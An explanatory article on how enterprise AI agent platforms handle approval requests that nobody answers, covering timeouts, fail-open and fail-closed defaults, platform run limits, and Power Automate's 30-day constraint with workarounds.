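# Timeouts and default outcomes when nobody answers an enterprise agent's approval request

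## How an agent's approval request comes to go unanswered

An enterprise AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that does work inside an organization's own software. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes such agents as reading context, calling tools and modifying systems of record, which are the databases that hold an organization's official account of its customers, stock or money. An agent that makes a mistake may pay the wrong supplier, whereas a chatbot would only display a wrong sentence, so many products let an organization make the agent wait for a person to allow or refuse a consequential action. Sometimes the person never replies, and the software needs a rule for what to do next.

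Agents of this sort are no longer rare. Microsoft (2026) reports that organizations registered more than 50 million of them in Agent 365, its service for keeping track of agents, between the service's launch in May 2026 and mid-November. A registered agent may seldom run, though, and may never ask anyone for approval. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 40 percent of respondents said their organizations were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent the year before.

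### Where the agent stops, and who is there

An approval gate is a point at which an agent must stop until someone allows or refuses a specific action. Designers use different rules to decide where to place gates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) places one wherever the estimated probability of success falls below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or its cost exceeds what the agent may spend alone.

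*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a system that manages work orders for chains of stores and uses a risk score to decide when the agent must stop for approval. Each tool starts with a base risk from 0 (low) to 3 (critical). The score rises by one point if the action can't be undone and by another if it affects more than ten records, and it falls by one if the action affects exactly one record. The agent stops if the total is 2 or more. Unless whoever registered the tool separately marked it as needing approval, a tool with a base risk of 1 can make an irreversible change to a single record without asking anyone, because it scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

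Some commercial products have an approval switch for each tool. In NinjaCat's *Human-in-the-Loop (v1)*, the person building the agent marks a tool as needing approval, and a card with the choices Allow and Deny appears before the tool runs. Microsoft (2026) listed a similar switch for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, as still in development on 1 September 2026. Microsoft described the switch as independent of the agent's instructions, so the software would stop the call even if the language model would have gone ahead without approval.

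In a chat window, the person who can approve a request is usually at the keyboard, but many enterprise agents start when nobody is there. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, an agent in Copilot Studio can start when a file appears in a folder, when someone completes a task, or when a timer runs out, for example every ten minutes. On the same page, Microsoft warns that an agent cannot continue the session if its flow is interrupted by missing information, and advises makers to set up authentication in advance so that users don't have to supply it. Makers cannot settle approvals in advance in the same way, because an approval gate is meant to require a person's decision.

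The request has to reach the approver wherever they might be. It may arrive as an email, a message in Teams or Slack, or an entry in a task list. NinjaCat, for example, labels a scheduled run "Awaiting approval" when it has stopped at an approval gate.

### The life of a request

Pan and Hou describe the early steps. The agent proposes an action, and the software finds that the action needs approval. The software saves a snapshot of the tool, the parameters, the records involved and the risk assessment. It then sends a request to the designated approver and suspends that line of work, though the agent may continue with other tasks. The request is pending until the approver answers. If the approver agrees, the software reloads the snapshot and resumes from the same point with the same parameters. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the refusal and the approver's reason.

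A pending request can also end without being approved or rejected, either because someone cancels it or because it expires when its deadline passes. Someone might cancel a request because the supplier has withdrawn the invoice, for example. Microsoft's *Human in the loop*, the reference page for workflow actions that involve people, describes the company's multistage approval process as cancelable. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed reference design, gives the approver's task a deadline from the moment the software creates it.

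An approval request can therefore end in yes, no, or no answer, and a design that provides only for the first two is incomplete. Pan and Hou's procedure has steps for approval and rejection but none for silence. Their protocol has no state for waiting for an approver, so this wait is not covered by their statement that no valid task can stall permanently because every unfinished state has a way out. If there were such a state, the way out would depend on a person. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer between agents and the systems they act on, does provide for silence. It allows a suspended action to be resolved by approval, by rejection, when a timeout expires, or when policy or circumstances change.

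The default outcome is what the system does with the action when the deadline passes without an answer. It is fail-closed if the system does not carry out the action, and fail-open if the system carries it out as if someone had approved it. Creatio's *Set up tool confirmation*, an undated page of product documentation, describes a fail-closed gate in which the agent receives a refusal after either a denial or a timeout and continues without running the tool. The sample agent in Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, last updated on 21 October 2026, also cancels the action in both cases. lvlup-sw's *Approval Flow*, a description of the approval pattern in workflow software, lists the fail-open variant, which it calls "implicit approval via no-response", as an alternative to its own explicit approval step. Other defaults also exist.

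Treating an expired request as a refusal settles what happens to the action, but it hides why approval wasn't given. A refusal means that somebody looked at the request and objected, whereas a request may expire because nobody looked at it. Asking again on Monday is sensible after an expiry but would be pestering after a refusal, and an agent that receives the same message in both cases, with no cause given, can't tell whether to ask again.

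### Approvals, questions and forms

Agents and workflows also send people requests for things other than approval, and those go unanswered too. Microsoft recommends involving a human when an agent needs "clarification, additional context, or explicit approval".

When an agent requests approval, it has every detail it needs to act, such as the payee, amount and account for a payment, and lacks only permission. If nobody answers, the software could therefore either take the action or not, which is why the choice of default outcome matters so much for approvals.

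With a clarifying question, the agent does not yet know what the person wants. Wang and colleagues give the example of two coding agents working for the same person. The first, at work on a report of each day's sales, needs to know in which time zone the day begins and ends; the second, at work on an online checkout, asks whether a customer may use a coupon on top of a loyalty discount. Here the agent has a way round the silence, since the answer may lie in old records. In the model that Wang and colleagues study, a question stays pending until the person answers it or the agent finds the answer and withdraws it. The prospects of finding it shrink with every attempt. If *p* is the probability that the answer is in the records at all, and *α* the probability that one search finds an answer that is there, then after *k* failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

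*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*).

With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, the first search has a 30 percent chance of success, the second 21 percent, the third 14 percent and the fourth 8 percent. An agent waiting for an approval cannot find it by searching, because old invoices do not contain the manager's consent to a new one.

The third prompt is a form that asks a person for missing data. Microsoft introduced one for Copilot Studio as a preview feature called "request for information". The workflow pauses and emails people chosen by its maker a form with fields for text, numbers or dates. It then uses the first response in the remaining steps. An insurer's workflow might use this to get a damage assessment from a field adjuster. A fail-open default makes little sense if nobody fills in the form, because the workflow would have to continue with an empty field or an invented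 figure unless its maker had supplied a fallback value.

The distinction is easy to lose. Microsoft offers both the form and the multistage approval through the same connector, the component that links a workflow to an outside service. A default outcome that suits an unanswered question about time zones could do real damage if someone applied it to a payment.

### Why nobody answers

The most obvious reason a request goes unanswered is that the reviewer is away. AgentField's documentation for its agent software gives a hypothetical but plausible example, in which a $2 million commercial property claim needs human review. The reviewer goes on vacation, and the claim stays pending forever because nobody built an expiry or a way to pass it to someone else.

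Sometimes the approver misses the notice. Heed's *Why Slack and Email Are Not a Human-in-the-Loop Strategy for AI Agents*, a vendor's blog post and so not a neutral source, points to messages that arrive at 2 a.m., in a busy channel, or on a day of back-to-back meetings. The message may also reach someone who cannot answer from the message itself. According to Microsoft's *Human in the loop*, guest users in an organization's Microsoft account cannot answer from the approval email and have to use the portal of Power Automate, Microsoft's workflow product. If the organization replaces the standard notification email with its own, everyone has to use the portal, because the replacement contains a link but no buttons.

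A request can also go unanswered because it goes to the wrong person. In Microsoft's connector, the maker identifies the approver by email address or user ID, and that entry can become outdated if the approver changes department or leaves the company while the agent keeps running. This mismatch will probably become more common. *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive* (Moore, 2026) promotes agents that belong to the organization and persist beyond any one person's role or tenure. That helps keep the process running, but its approval step may still name someone who has left.

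Too many requests can have the same effect as an absent approver. Wang and colleagues model clarifying questions, but approvals wait in the same sort of queue. In their model, the person is available in any given period with probability *a* and answers at most one question per period, so a lone question waits 1/*a* periods on average, and the last of *n* waiting questions waits *n*/*a*. If eight agents each have a question waiting for a manager who is available in one period out of four, the last answer comes after 32 periods on average, which is a full eight-hour working day if a period lasts fifteen minutes. The model assumes that availability in each period is independent of the period before, which suits a manager who checks messages between meetings but not a weekend, when the chance of being available stays near zero for two days. It also doesn't cover an approver who has left, because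 *a* must be greater than zero, which means every question eventually gets an answer.

Reluctance is harder to document, because a person who would rather not decide leaves no record of it. The design in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* lets an approver allow, deny or modify an action, or ask for more evidence. If a product offers only yes and no, an approver with doubts can otherwise only leave the request unanswered. An approval can also put the approver's name on record. In a sample expense workflow from Cloudflare, the program logs the approver's name before it processes the claim. Someone unsure about an invoice may well prefer to have a colleague approve it and be named in the log.

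In all of these cases, the software receives no reply before the deadline, so it can't distinguish a manager who is on a plane from one who has read the request and dislikes it.

### A payment on a Friday evening

The example from here on is accounts payable, the part of a finance department that pays suppliers, where agents already work. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent that monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the details, matches the supplier and drafts a purchase invoice in Business Central, Microsoft's accounting system. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* lists creating a new supplier and converting a draft into a purchase invoice as high-risk actions that need a person's approval, and adds that the agent never posts an invoice by itself. When the agent creates a supplier record, the record stays blocked until a person unblocks it, because many auditors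 expect someone to phone the supplier first. If nobody responds, the supplier stays blocked and the invoice goes no further.

Now suppose a company's agent can also send the money. On a Friday evening, it finishes checking a supplier's invoice and asks the finance manager to approve a $12,000 payment. The manager is away, so the request sits unanswered in an inbox. Approval is the only thing the agent still needs. If the invoice is genuine, the supplier may charge a late fee or hold back a delivery when the company doesn't pay. But if the company pays a forged invoice, the money may be gone before anyone returns to work.

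Whoever configured the agent either decided how long the request stays open and whether the payment goes out when that time is up, or left both to the product's defaults. Other questions are whom else the agent could ask while the manager is away, and whether the manager's approval still counts if it comes on Monday or a week later.

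## How long agents wait, and what ends the wait

If the agent asks for approval of the $12,000 payment at 6 p.m. on Friday and the finance manager opens the message at 9 a.m. on Monday, the request has to stay open for 63 hours. It may close sooner because of the company's deadline for an answer, or because of a limit somebody else set for unrelated reasons, such as how long a platform lets any program run.

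### Five clocks

| Clock | Starts when | What happens when it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Request timeout | the software sends the request | the request closes and the default outcome applies |
| Run-duration limit | the run starts, often well before the request | the platform ends the whole run, including any request in it |
| Session idle limit | the agent's session stops working | the platform may close the session to free its resources |
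| Credential lifetime | a system issues a login or a link | the agent can no longer act, or the approver can no longer answer |
| Record retention | usually when the run ends | the platform deletes the history |

The first four clocks can all cut the manager's time short, and the shortest one decides. Let *T* be the request timeout, *R* the run-duration limit, *e* the time the run has already used when the request goes out, *I* the idle limit, and *C* the time left on the credentials. The manager then has

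*W* = min(*T*, *R* − *e*, *I*, *C*)

to give an answer that still works. A clock that doesn't exist on a given platform counts as infinite.

Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a tutorial from a maker of search and monitoring software, shows how *R* can determine how long an agent waits. In its example, an agent investigates a failing online checkout, and an engineer has to approve the repair. The approval step has no timeout of its own, but the whole workflow has a 30-minute limit, which also covers the log search and the agent's analysis before the request. If those take six minutes, the engineer has 24 minutes to respond.

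The limit can also depend on how the maker builds the pause. Retool, a product for building internal business software, lets a run last 30 hours, or 60 days if it is asynchronous and contains a block designed for waiting or for a person's task, according to its *Workflow limits* documentation. If the maker instead wrote a loop that kept checking for the manager's reply, the run could last at most 30 hours. A run that started at 6 p.m. on Friday would end at midnight on Saturday night, 33 hours before the manager was back. Power Automate's limit is 30 days.

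Reaching a run-duration limit is worse than reaching a request timeout because the platform also ends the workflow that was supposed to handle the missing reply. For example, a designer might give a manager seven days to approve a payment and then have the workflow ask the manager's deputy. If the platform ends the run after 30 hours, the manager doesn't get the full seven days, and the workflow never asks the deputy.

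Credentials can expire while a request is still pending. In a blog post about approval emails, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends links that last longer than its usual temporary ones, because the approver may be on vacation. Once the link expires, the approver can't answer from the email, even though the workflow is still waiting. The agent's own login can expire too. Anthropic's *Start a session* describes one remedy in Claude Managed Agents, the company's hosted service for running agents. Customers store the credentials for outside tools in a vault, and Anthropic renews the access tokens.

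Record retention seldom ends a wait, because the retention period usually starts only after the run has closed. It matters when somebody later asks why a payment never went out. Step Functions, AWS's workflow service, keeps a run's history for 90 days after it closes, according to AWS's *Step Functions service quotas*, and customers can ask AWS to shorten this to 30. Cloudflare's workflow service keeps it for three days on the free plan and seven on the paid plan, which customers can extend to up to 30, according to the company's *Limits*. An auditor who arrives a month later would need a separate copy of the history.

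### Running programs and saved records

The simplest way for an agent to wait is to leave its program running. The program sends the request and pauses at that line of code until a reply arrives. This works in a chat window, where the reply may take seconds, but it is fragile over a weekend because the program's place in the work is stored only in one machine's memory, and a restart erases it.

The machine running the agent may also have a time limit. Docker's cloud sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running software, expire after an hour by default. Docker then stops the sandboxes it can resume and deletes the rest. An agent that sent its request from one of them at 6 p.m. would have stopped by 7 p.m., possibly permanently. If nothing stops the machine, the customer can keep paying for it. TanStack's *Reaping & Retention (Advanced)*, part of the documentation for a programming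 library, warns that a sandbox left open for a user who never comes back "bills forever" unless a clean-up process destroys it.

With durable state, the software instead saves a record of the pending request, like the snapshot in Pan and Hou's procedure, so the program can shut down until an answer arrives or the deadline passes.

The sample agent from Temporal, whose software runs long workflows, does this with a signal and a timer. The workflow records the ID of its request, notifies the approver, and waits until a decision arrives or the timer runs out, whichever comes first. The decision arrives as a signal, a message from outside that Temporal delivers to a particular run. The workflow accepts the decision only if it carries the ID of the pending request, so an answer to last week's request can't release this week's payment. Temporal also stores the timer, so a crash doesn't erase the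 deadline or restart the countdown. The wait can last for hours, for days or indefinitely, and it uses no computing power. The default is five minutes, which suits a demonstration, but a company that copied the code unchanged would close its payment request at 6:05 p.m.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, whose sample configuration is dated 13 August 2026, describes a built-in function called waitForApproval that can hold a request for months or years without keeping the agent running. In the example, an approver has seven days to respond to an expense claim. By contrast, Cloudflare expects exchanges to end within minutes when questions arrive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

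Resuming is harder than waiting, because the program must not repeat what it did before the pause. Cloudflare has a method for agents that work by writing and running code. When the code reaches a tool that needs approval, the software records the call and its arguments and stops. After the approval, it reruns the code from the beginning, but takes the result of each finished call from a log instead of making the call again. Then it makes the approved call and continues. If the code had paid one supplier before stopping to ask about another, the rerun would not pay the first supplier again.

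On Cloudflare's paid plan, an account can run 50,000 workflows at once. Waiting workflows don't count toward this limit, so millions of requests can be pending at the same time. If the account is at its limit when the manager approves the payment, the workflow joins a queue, so the approval may not take effect immediately.

Step Functions identifies each paused step with a task token, a long random string. According to AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions*, the workflow sends the token to the system that will collect the answer, then pauses until that system returns the token with a report of success or failure. If the step times out, Step Functions generates a new token, so an approval button that carries the old one presumably won't work for a repeated request.

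In AWS Step Functions, a step waiting for its task token to be returned will wait until the run reaches its maximum age of one year, unless a shorter deadline is set. AWS does not extend the one-year limit, although Serverless Land's sample page *Wait for callback* describes the pause as indefinite. AWS recommends setting a shorter limit so that runs don't get stuck, and the example in its guide uses ten minutes. Express workflows, a faster type that can last only five minutes, don't support task tokens, so they can't use this method to wait for approval.

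### Requests with no deadline

Some products set no deadline. According to Anthropic's undated page *Permission policies*, a Claude Managed Agents session pauses when a tool call needs confirmation and "waits indefinitely for a response". The customer's program receives a notice of the call, shows it to a person, and sends back a response allowing or denying it.

A company can end up with such a wait without choosing it. By default, the service's built-in tools run without approval, but tools connected through MCP require it. If the company connects its payment system through MCP and leaves the setting alone, every payment waits for approval with no deadline. The service also has an automatic setting, in which Anthropic's server allows calls it classifies as safe, denies those it classifies as high-risk, and refers a call to a person only when it can't classify it. The company therefore doesn't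 know in advance which calls will need somebody on duty.

Anthropic documents one exception. A session can contain a workflow run with several threads, which are separate lines of work. If a call from one of these threads needs confirmation, it waits only until the run finishes with that thread or ends. A paused session normally sends a notice that it is idle, but it may not do so while other work in the session continues. A program that watches only for idle sessions would then miss the request, and the run might end before anyone saw it. Anthropic therefore tells developers to respond to the notice of the call itself. It also warns that interrupting the session may leave the call waiting, in which case someone still has to allow or deny it.

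Outside workflow runs, a person can still end the wait by accident. Anthropic's *Session operations* lists archiving, deletion and unrecoverable errors among the things that end a session. A session has the status "idle" both when it is waiting for confirmation and when it has finished its work. A nightly cleanup script that archived every idle session would therefore also archive the one with the unanswered payment request. To avoid that, the script would have to check the reason each session stopped, which appears separately from the status.

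The files in the agent's workspace don't last as long as the session, either. *Claude Managed Agents Sessions*, a set of independent notes on Anthropic's documentation, gives their lifetime as 30 days from the creation of the sandbox, regardless of activity. If the manager approved a payment after six weeks, the conversation would still be there, but the agent would resume in an empty workspace. The payment would fail if the instruction for it was in one of the lost files.

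Qoder, which also runs agents in the cloud, has a very similar gate but puts a time limit on pending actions. The session goes idle, the customer's program receives a notice, and a person approves or denies the action. If nobody answers before the session's idle timeout, Qoder may reclaim the session. The documentation of the gate doesn't give the length of that timeout or explain what happens to an answer that arrives afterwards. Idle timeouts normally exist to clear away abandoned sessions, but this one also applies to a request that a manager plans to answer on Monday. A company that moved its payments agent from Anthropic's service to Qoder's could keep every approval gate but lose the guarantee that a request would wait.

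### What an endless wait costs

AWS's *GENREL03-BP02 Implement timeout mechanisms on agentic workflows* advises developers to end sessions that are waiting for user input and rates the risk of having no timeouts as high. The main benefit it lists is freeing resources that a long-running process would otherwise consume.

That reason is strong for a program that stays in memory while it waits, but much weaker for one whose state is saved to durable storage. AWS charges for long-running workflows by the number of steps they complete, and according to a post on the AWS compute blog, pausing one for up to a year costs nothing extra. Alibaba Cloud charges half a yuan per hour while an agent's session is running and nothing while it is idle. A long wait does more harm by delaying the work that depends on the request.

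ServiceNow, whose software many organizations use to track IT faults and other requests, provides the clearest examples. Its agents' tools can be either autonomous or supervised, meaning a person must approve their use. In *ServiceNow AI Agent Trigger Issue*, a thread on the company's user forum, YashKumarV (2025) wanted an agent to start whenever someone reported an incident. The agent ran once but did not run again when YashKumarV retried it for the same record because, according to the log, a conversation for that record was still open or in progress. An unanswered question can therefore block the agent's next attempt at the same incident, even if that attempt has nothing to do with the question.

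YashKumarV then switched the tools from supervised to autonomous, which removed the approval step, and the trigger began to work. Other users in the thread offered two explanations. One is that a supervised agent has to wait for approval, which interrupts an automatic start. The other is that the agent was running under the identity of the person who had reported the incident, who probably lacked the role needed to answer the request. Nobody in the thread established which was right. The most serious consequence of an endless wait may be that people under pressure to clear a blockage will be tempted to remove the approval step, even for actions that need it.

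The second explanation is plausible because ServiceNow restricts who can answer. According to ServiceNow's *In-product experience for agentic workflows*, updated on 4 November 2025, only the person named in the "Supervised by" field can respond to a workflow's questions. Colleagues can only read them, so if that person is on leave, a team may see what is holding up an incident but be unable to do anything about it.

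ServiceNow evidently recognizes the problem, since it has a support article, KB2417915, titled "AI Agent Executions Stuck in 'Ongoing' Status Due to Supervised Mode Configuration". Supervised mode does not explain every stuck run, however. In *Agentic Workflow gets stuck after trigger*, another user recommended the article to the poster, adityavsing, who doubted that it applied because the same workflow had passed many tests before all its runs suddenly stopped.

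Clearing a stuck run can take several attempts. The user can choose Cancel on the workflow's card. If that fails, an administrator can find and terminate the background job behind the run, as replies to SN Arch Guy (2025) suggested in *How Do You Abort/Stop a Running AI Agent*. SN Arch Guy found no related transactions to terminate, although one of the runs had been cancelled "after some timeout period" of unstated length. Ending the conversation may not clear the run. In *Virtual agent conversation does not stop*, a thread that doesn't involve an approval, a user ended a conversation by hand in January 2026 and found that the agent's execution plan was still listed as in progress. Administrators can also filter the table of execution plans for those in progress and cancel the stuck ones.

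The problem also occurs outside ServiceNow, in the Rovo agents made by Atlassian, the company behind the project-tracking software Jira. In *Rovo Agents stopped working well from Automation*, a developer describes agents that worked for weeks when Jira's automation rules started them, then began to stop partway. Sometimes they stopped to wait for more input, although nobody can type a reply to an agent that a rule has started. The rules reported no errors.

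### The argument for holding

Despite these drawbacks, there is a good argument for a hold, which keeps a request pending with no deadline. The company doesn't pay anyone without permission, and the request is still there when the manager returns from a two-week vacation. If the manager approves it, the agent can continue where it stopped, though the facts behind the request may have changed by then. With a deadline, the designer has to guess how long people may reasonably be away, and if the guess is too short, finished work is lost.

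This argument depends on someone being able to see the queue. If an agent sends 40 requests a day and one in twenty is never answered, the backlog grows by ten every five-day week, and without a deadline those requests stay there indefinitely. Elastic warns that without a proper view of pending decisions, a safe pause "quietly becomes an invisible backlog", and recommends an inbox that shows each request's age, owner, severity and target.

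Existing tools provide parts of such an inbox. ServiceNow lets users filter workflows by state and displays an alert when one needs an answer. Anthropic can notify a customer's system when a session pauses, and a person who connects to that session from a terminal can see the waiting call and allow or deny it. Cloudflare's sample code lists pending approvals with the amount, a description and the name of the person who asked. It records when each request arrived but doesn't display the time, and it has no field for the person who is supposed to answer.

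Even with a good inbox, circumstances can change while a request is on hold. If the supplier offers a discount that ends on Sunday, the manager will still find the request on Monday, but the discount will have expired. Holding therefore suits actions that can wait without much harm, on platforms that don't impose a shorter time limit. Someone also has to review old requests occasionally and cancel those that no longer need an answer.

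## The 30-day limit in Power Automate and Copilot Studio

A payments agent built in Copilot Studio can wait at most 30 days for an approval, because Copilot Studio handles approvals through Power Automate, which limits each run to 30 days. That is long enough to cover the finance manager's weekend, but it may be too short for an approval that has to pass through two departments in August. If the agent is answering somebody in a chat, the limit is about two minutes.

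### How the agent asks

Copilot Studio handles the wait for approval in an agent flow, a fixed sequence of steps that an agent or an event can start. The language model reads the invoice and matches the supplier. The agent flow then sends the approval request, waits, and releases the payment.

The simplest way to request approval is a step called "Start and wait for an approval", which Microsoft's *Standard approvals* lists for both Copilot Studio and Power Automate. According to Microsoft's *Differences between flow approval actions*, this step blocks the run until the approvers answer or the step times out.

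A multistage approval asks several people in turn. Microsoft's *Advanced approvals in agent flows (preview)* gives the example of an insurance claim that goes to customer service and then, if it meets a condition set by the maker, to an adjuster. Unless the maker adds conditions, an approval moves the request to the next stage and a rejection ends the process. Microsoft describes no path for a stage that nobody answers. In the preview version, makers couldn't assign the same person to two stages, so each stage brought in another person who might be away. If each of three approvers has a 10 percent chance of being on leave, the chance that at least one is away is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. Multistage approvals left preview on 15 October 2025, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced by itelio, an IT services company, and Microsoft may since have changed the restriction on repeating approvers.

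Microsoft's *Request information from humans in the loop* also doesn't cover what happens if nobody fills in a request for information, the emailed form described earlier. Microsoft's reference page for the connector lists no timeout for either action. That is weak evidence that none exists, because the reference page for ordinary approvals doesn't list one either, even though makers can set one for those approvals in the step's general settings.

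The 30-day limit on a run applies whatever the maker sets. Bertram (2026) states in *Stop Copilot Auto-Approvals with a Human-in-the-Loop Flow* that pauses in Copilot Studio inherit this limit from Power Automate.

### Thirty days, 29.5 or 28

According to Microsoft's page of Power Automate limits, a run can last up to 30 days from its start time, including pending steps such as approvals. After that, "any pending steps time out". Jones (2026), in *Power Automate’s 30-Day Run Limit*, quotes this wording and checked it against Microsoft's documentation on 24 August 2026. The rule dates back to at least 2018, when SharePains (2018), a blog about Microsoft's workflow products, copied a very similar entry from Microsoft's limits page.

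Other sources, including some from Microsoft, give different figures. An undated Microsoft support article on approvals that time out after 28 days says that Power Automate enforces the approval timeout at 29.5 days and that any flow still running after 30 days fails, but it doesn't explain why its readers were seeing 28. Microsoft's page of known issues with approvals, also undated, says that an approval flow can wait at most 28 days before it fails. In *Long run automate flow*, a question on Microsoft's support site, Arshad (2026) reported that leave requests expired after 29 days.

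Some of the confusion probably comes from Power Automate's separate limit on how long it keeps run history. Jones reports that Microsoft documents this limit as 30 days too, while Collab365 Spaces' *Community pattern keeps Power Automate run history past 28 days* gives the default in the Power Automate portal as 28. Because the two limits are so close, the early steps of a run may be about to disappear from the log by the time a maker hears that its month-old approval has failed.

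Microsoft's documentation doesn't explain the difference between the 28-day and 29.5-day figures. A maker who wants the flow to do something useful after a missed deadline should plan for 28 days, because Microsoft warns that a flow may fail as early as that.

### A second approver with too little time

Suppose the company requires two approvals for the $12,000 payment, first from the department head and then from the finance manager. The agent flow starts at 9 a.m. on 1 October and immediately asks the department head, who answers on day 18 (19 October). The flow then asks the finance manager in a separate approval step with a 14-day timeout, so the finance manager's deadline is day 32 (2 November).

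The run will not last that long. In the notation used earlier, the request timeout *T* is 14 days, the run-duration limit *R* is 30, and the run has already used *e* = 18. If no other clock is shorter, the finance manager has

*W* = min(14, 30 − 18) = 12 days.

The run ends at 9 a.m. on 31 October, two days before the deadline the maker set. A manager who has been told to answer by 2 November and comes back on the 1st is too late.

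Whether the flow can still react depends on which of Microsoft's figures applies and when the count starts. In the table, every platform limit is assumed to run from the start of the flow.

| Limit | Wait ends on | Time for the finance manager | Can a timeout branch run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's 14-day timeout | day 32 | 14 days | No, the run has already ended |
| 30-day run limit | day 30 | 12 days | Probably not |
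| 29.5-day approval timeout | day 29.5 | 11.5 days | Yes, for up to 12 hours |
| 28-day wait | day 28 | 10 days | No, the flow fails |

If the 28 or 29.5 days start only when the flow sends the finance manager's request, they would end on day 46 or day 47.5, after the 30-day limit had already stopped the run.

On Microsoft's community forum, lukasa3 asked how to keep an approval open for longer than 30 days, and another user, VJR, suggested catching the timeout at 30 days and then waiting another 30. lukasa3 replied that flows seem to fail after 30 days even if the maker has added a timeout branch. Microsoft's support article is more consistent with lukasa3's reply. VJR's suggestion also wouldn't work because the new wait would belong to the same run, which would have no time left.

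A safer design keeps the total of all waits on any one path, plus the time the timeout branch needs, under 28 days. If the department head and the finance manager each get 12 days, the last deadline falls no later than day 24. That leaves the timeout branch four days, which is enough to ask somebody else. Under this design, the department head's answer on day 18 would have come too late, but the company would have known about the delay on day 12.

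### Setting a deadline and catching it

In Power Automate, makers set the deadline for an approval in the "Action timeout" field, under the settings of "Start and wait for an approval". The default is 30 days, according to the tutorial site SPGuides, so if a maker doesn't change it, the platform's limit becomes the company's deadline.

The timeout field takes a duration in ISO 8601, an international notation for dates and times. P3D means three days, PT6H six hours and PT30M thirty minutes. The T marks the start of the time units. Without it, M stands for months, so P30M means thirty months. Days are calendar days, so a request sent at 6 p.m. on Friday with a timeout of P2D closes at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before the finance manager is back. With P3D, it closes at 6 p.m. on Monday, which gives the manager one working day.

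The timeout only ends the wait. Another setting, "Configure run after", controls what the flow does next by specifying which results of the previous step allow a step to start. Normally a step starts only if the one before it succeeded. If the approval times out and the maker has built nothing to catch that, Power Automate skips the later steps and the run fails. The payment isn't sent, and nobody tells the supplier or finance unless someone notices the failed run. Jones warns that people are then left unsure whether the request was rejected, lost or still pending.

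To handle a timeout, the maker adds a branch after the approval, ticks "has timed out" for its first step and clears "is successful". If the maker forgets to clear "is successful", the branch also runs after an ordinary answer, and somebody gets a warning about a request the manager has already answered. Wise Owl, a training company, puts the branch's steps inside a scope, a container that applies one setting to the whole group.

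The opposite mistake is more expensive because the flow pays when nobody replies. This happens if the maker ticks "has timed out" on the payment step itself and no step in between checks the manager's answer. Some makers want automatic approval, and SPGuides lists it among the things a flow can do after a timeout, but here a single checkbox can cause it by accident.

Jones recommends that the branch update the company's own record of the invoice and notify a named person. If the invoice is marked "Expired", the accounts team knows it can restart the request, which it wouldn't know from a failed run in a log. Bertram also recommends recording every timeout in the same log as the approvals and refusals. Both recommend testing the branch with a request that nobody answers, and Jones suggests a short timeout for the test. Wise Owl tests with a one-minute timeout and then suggests changing it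 to 29 days. That is risky because it exceeds the 28 days on Microsoft's known-issues page and leaves only one day of the 30-day limit for any steps before the approval.

According to Microsoft's known-issues page, when a flow fails after 28 days, its approval request stays in the approver's action center (the list of requests in Power Automate). The finance manager might open it in November and find a request that looks live, although no flow is waiting for the answer. The person who made the request, or an administrator, has to delete it by hand.

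### Keeping a request open past 30 days

Microsoft's documented way past the limit is to use two flows, one to send the request and one to act on the response, so that no run has to wait for an answer. *Long-lived approvals and flows on Common Data Service*, an archived Microsoft release note from 2019, describes this method. Common Data Service is the old name of Dataverse, Microsoft's database for business applications.

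The sending flow uses the step "Create an approval", which writes a record to Dataverse and notifies the approver without making the flow wait. The flow saves the approval's ID next to the invoice and ends, perhaps within seconds. The request then exists only as a database record, so there is no run for the 30-day limit to stop. When the manager answers, the record changes, which starts the response flow. This is a new run with its own 30-day limit, and it uses the ID to find the invoice, then pays or cancels.

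Matthew Devaney's *Extend A Power Automate Approval Over The 30 Day Limit* applies the method to budget requests. A SharePoint list holds each request's title, amount, requester and status, and an extra column stores the approval ID.

Bertram describes a variant in which the response flow takes the stored ID and uses the step "Wait for an approval". If that flow starts on the day of the request, it also has a 30-day limit. Starting it after the manager has answered is also risky, because Microsoft warns that a flow can get stuck if somebody responds before it reaches the wait step. A flow that starts when the Dataverse record changes avoids both problems.

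This method holds the request until someone answers, so a company that wants a deadline has to build one. Jones suggests storing a due date and a next-action date in the company's own record, and running a scheduled flow that looks for overdue requests, sends reminders and marks the expired ones. The response flow also needs protection against running twice, since Power Automate can retry a flow or trigger it more than once, and one click by the manager could then pay the supplier twice. Before paying, the flow should check that the invoice is still awaiting approval and that no payment already exists under the same key.

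According to Microsoft's preview page, multistage approvals did not support separate create and wait actions. If that is still true, a company with two slow approvers would have to build the stages from ordinary approvals, each with its own record.

The method also requires Dataverse, which Arshad's company didn't have. According to the only substantive reply to Arshad's question, an AI-generated answer on Microsoft's site, there was no supported way to keep an approval pending indefinitely in a single run without Dataverse. The company could still keep the state of each leave request in SharePoint and have a later run send a new approval request when the old one expires. Jones describes this kind of process, which combines short runs with a lasting record, but cautions that a SharePoint list doesn't change how long each approval can wait.

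Several simpler ideas don't work, and Jones explains why:

- A delay of 40 days still sits inside a run that ends after 30.
- A child flow, which is a flow started by another flow, doesn't restart the clock of the parent that is waiting for it.
- Starting a new copy of the flow every 29 days does create a new run, but without a shared record the copies may send duplicate requests or lose track of which invoice they belong to.

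Microsoft's 2019 release note also mentions runs of up to a year, but only for flows that used nothing except the Common Data Service connector and built-in actions. This seems to exclude flows that wait on the approvals connector.

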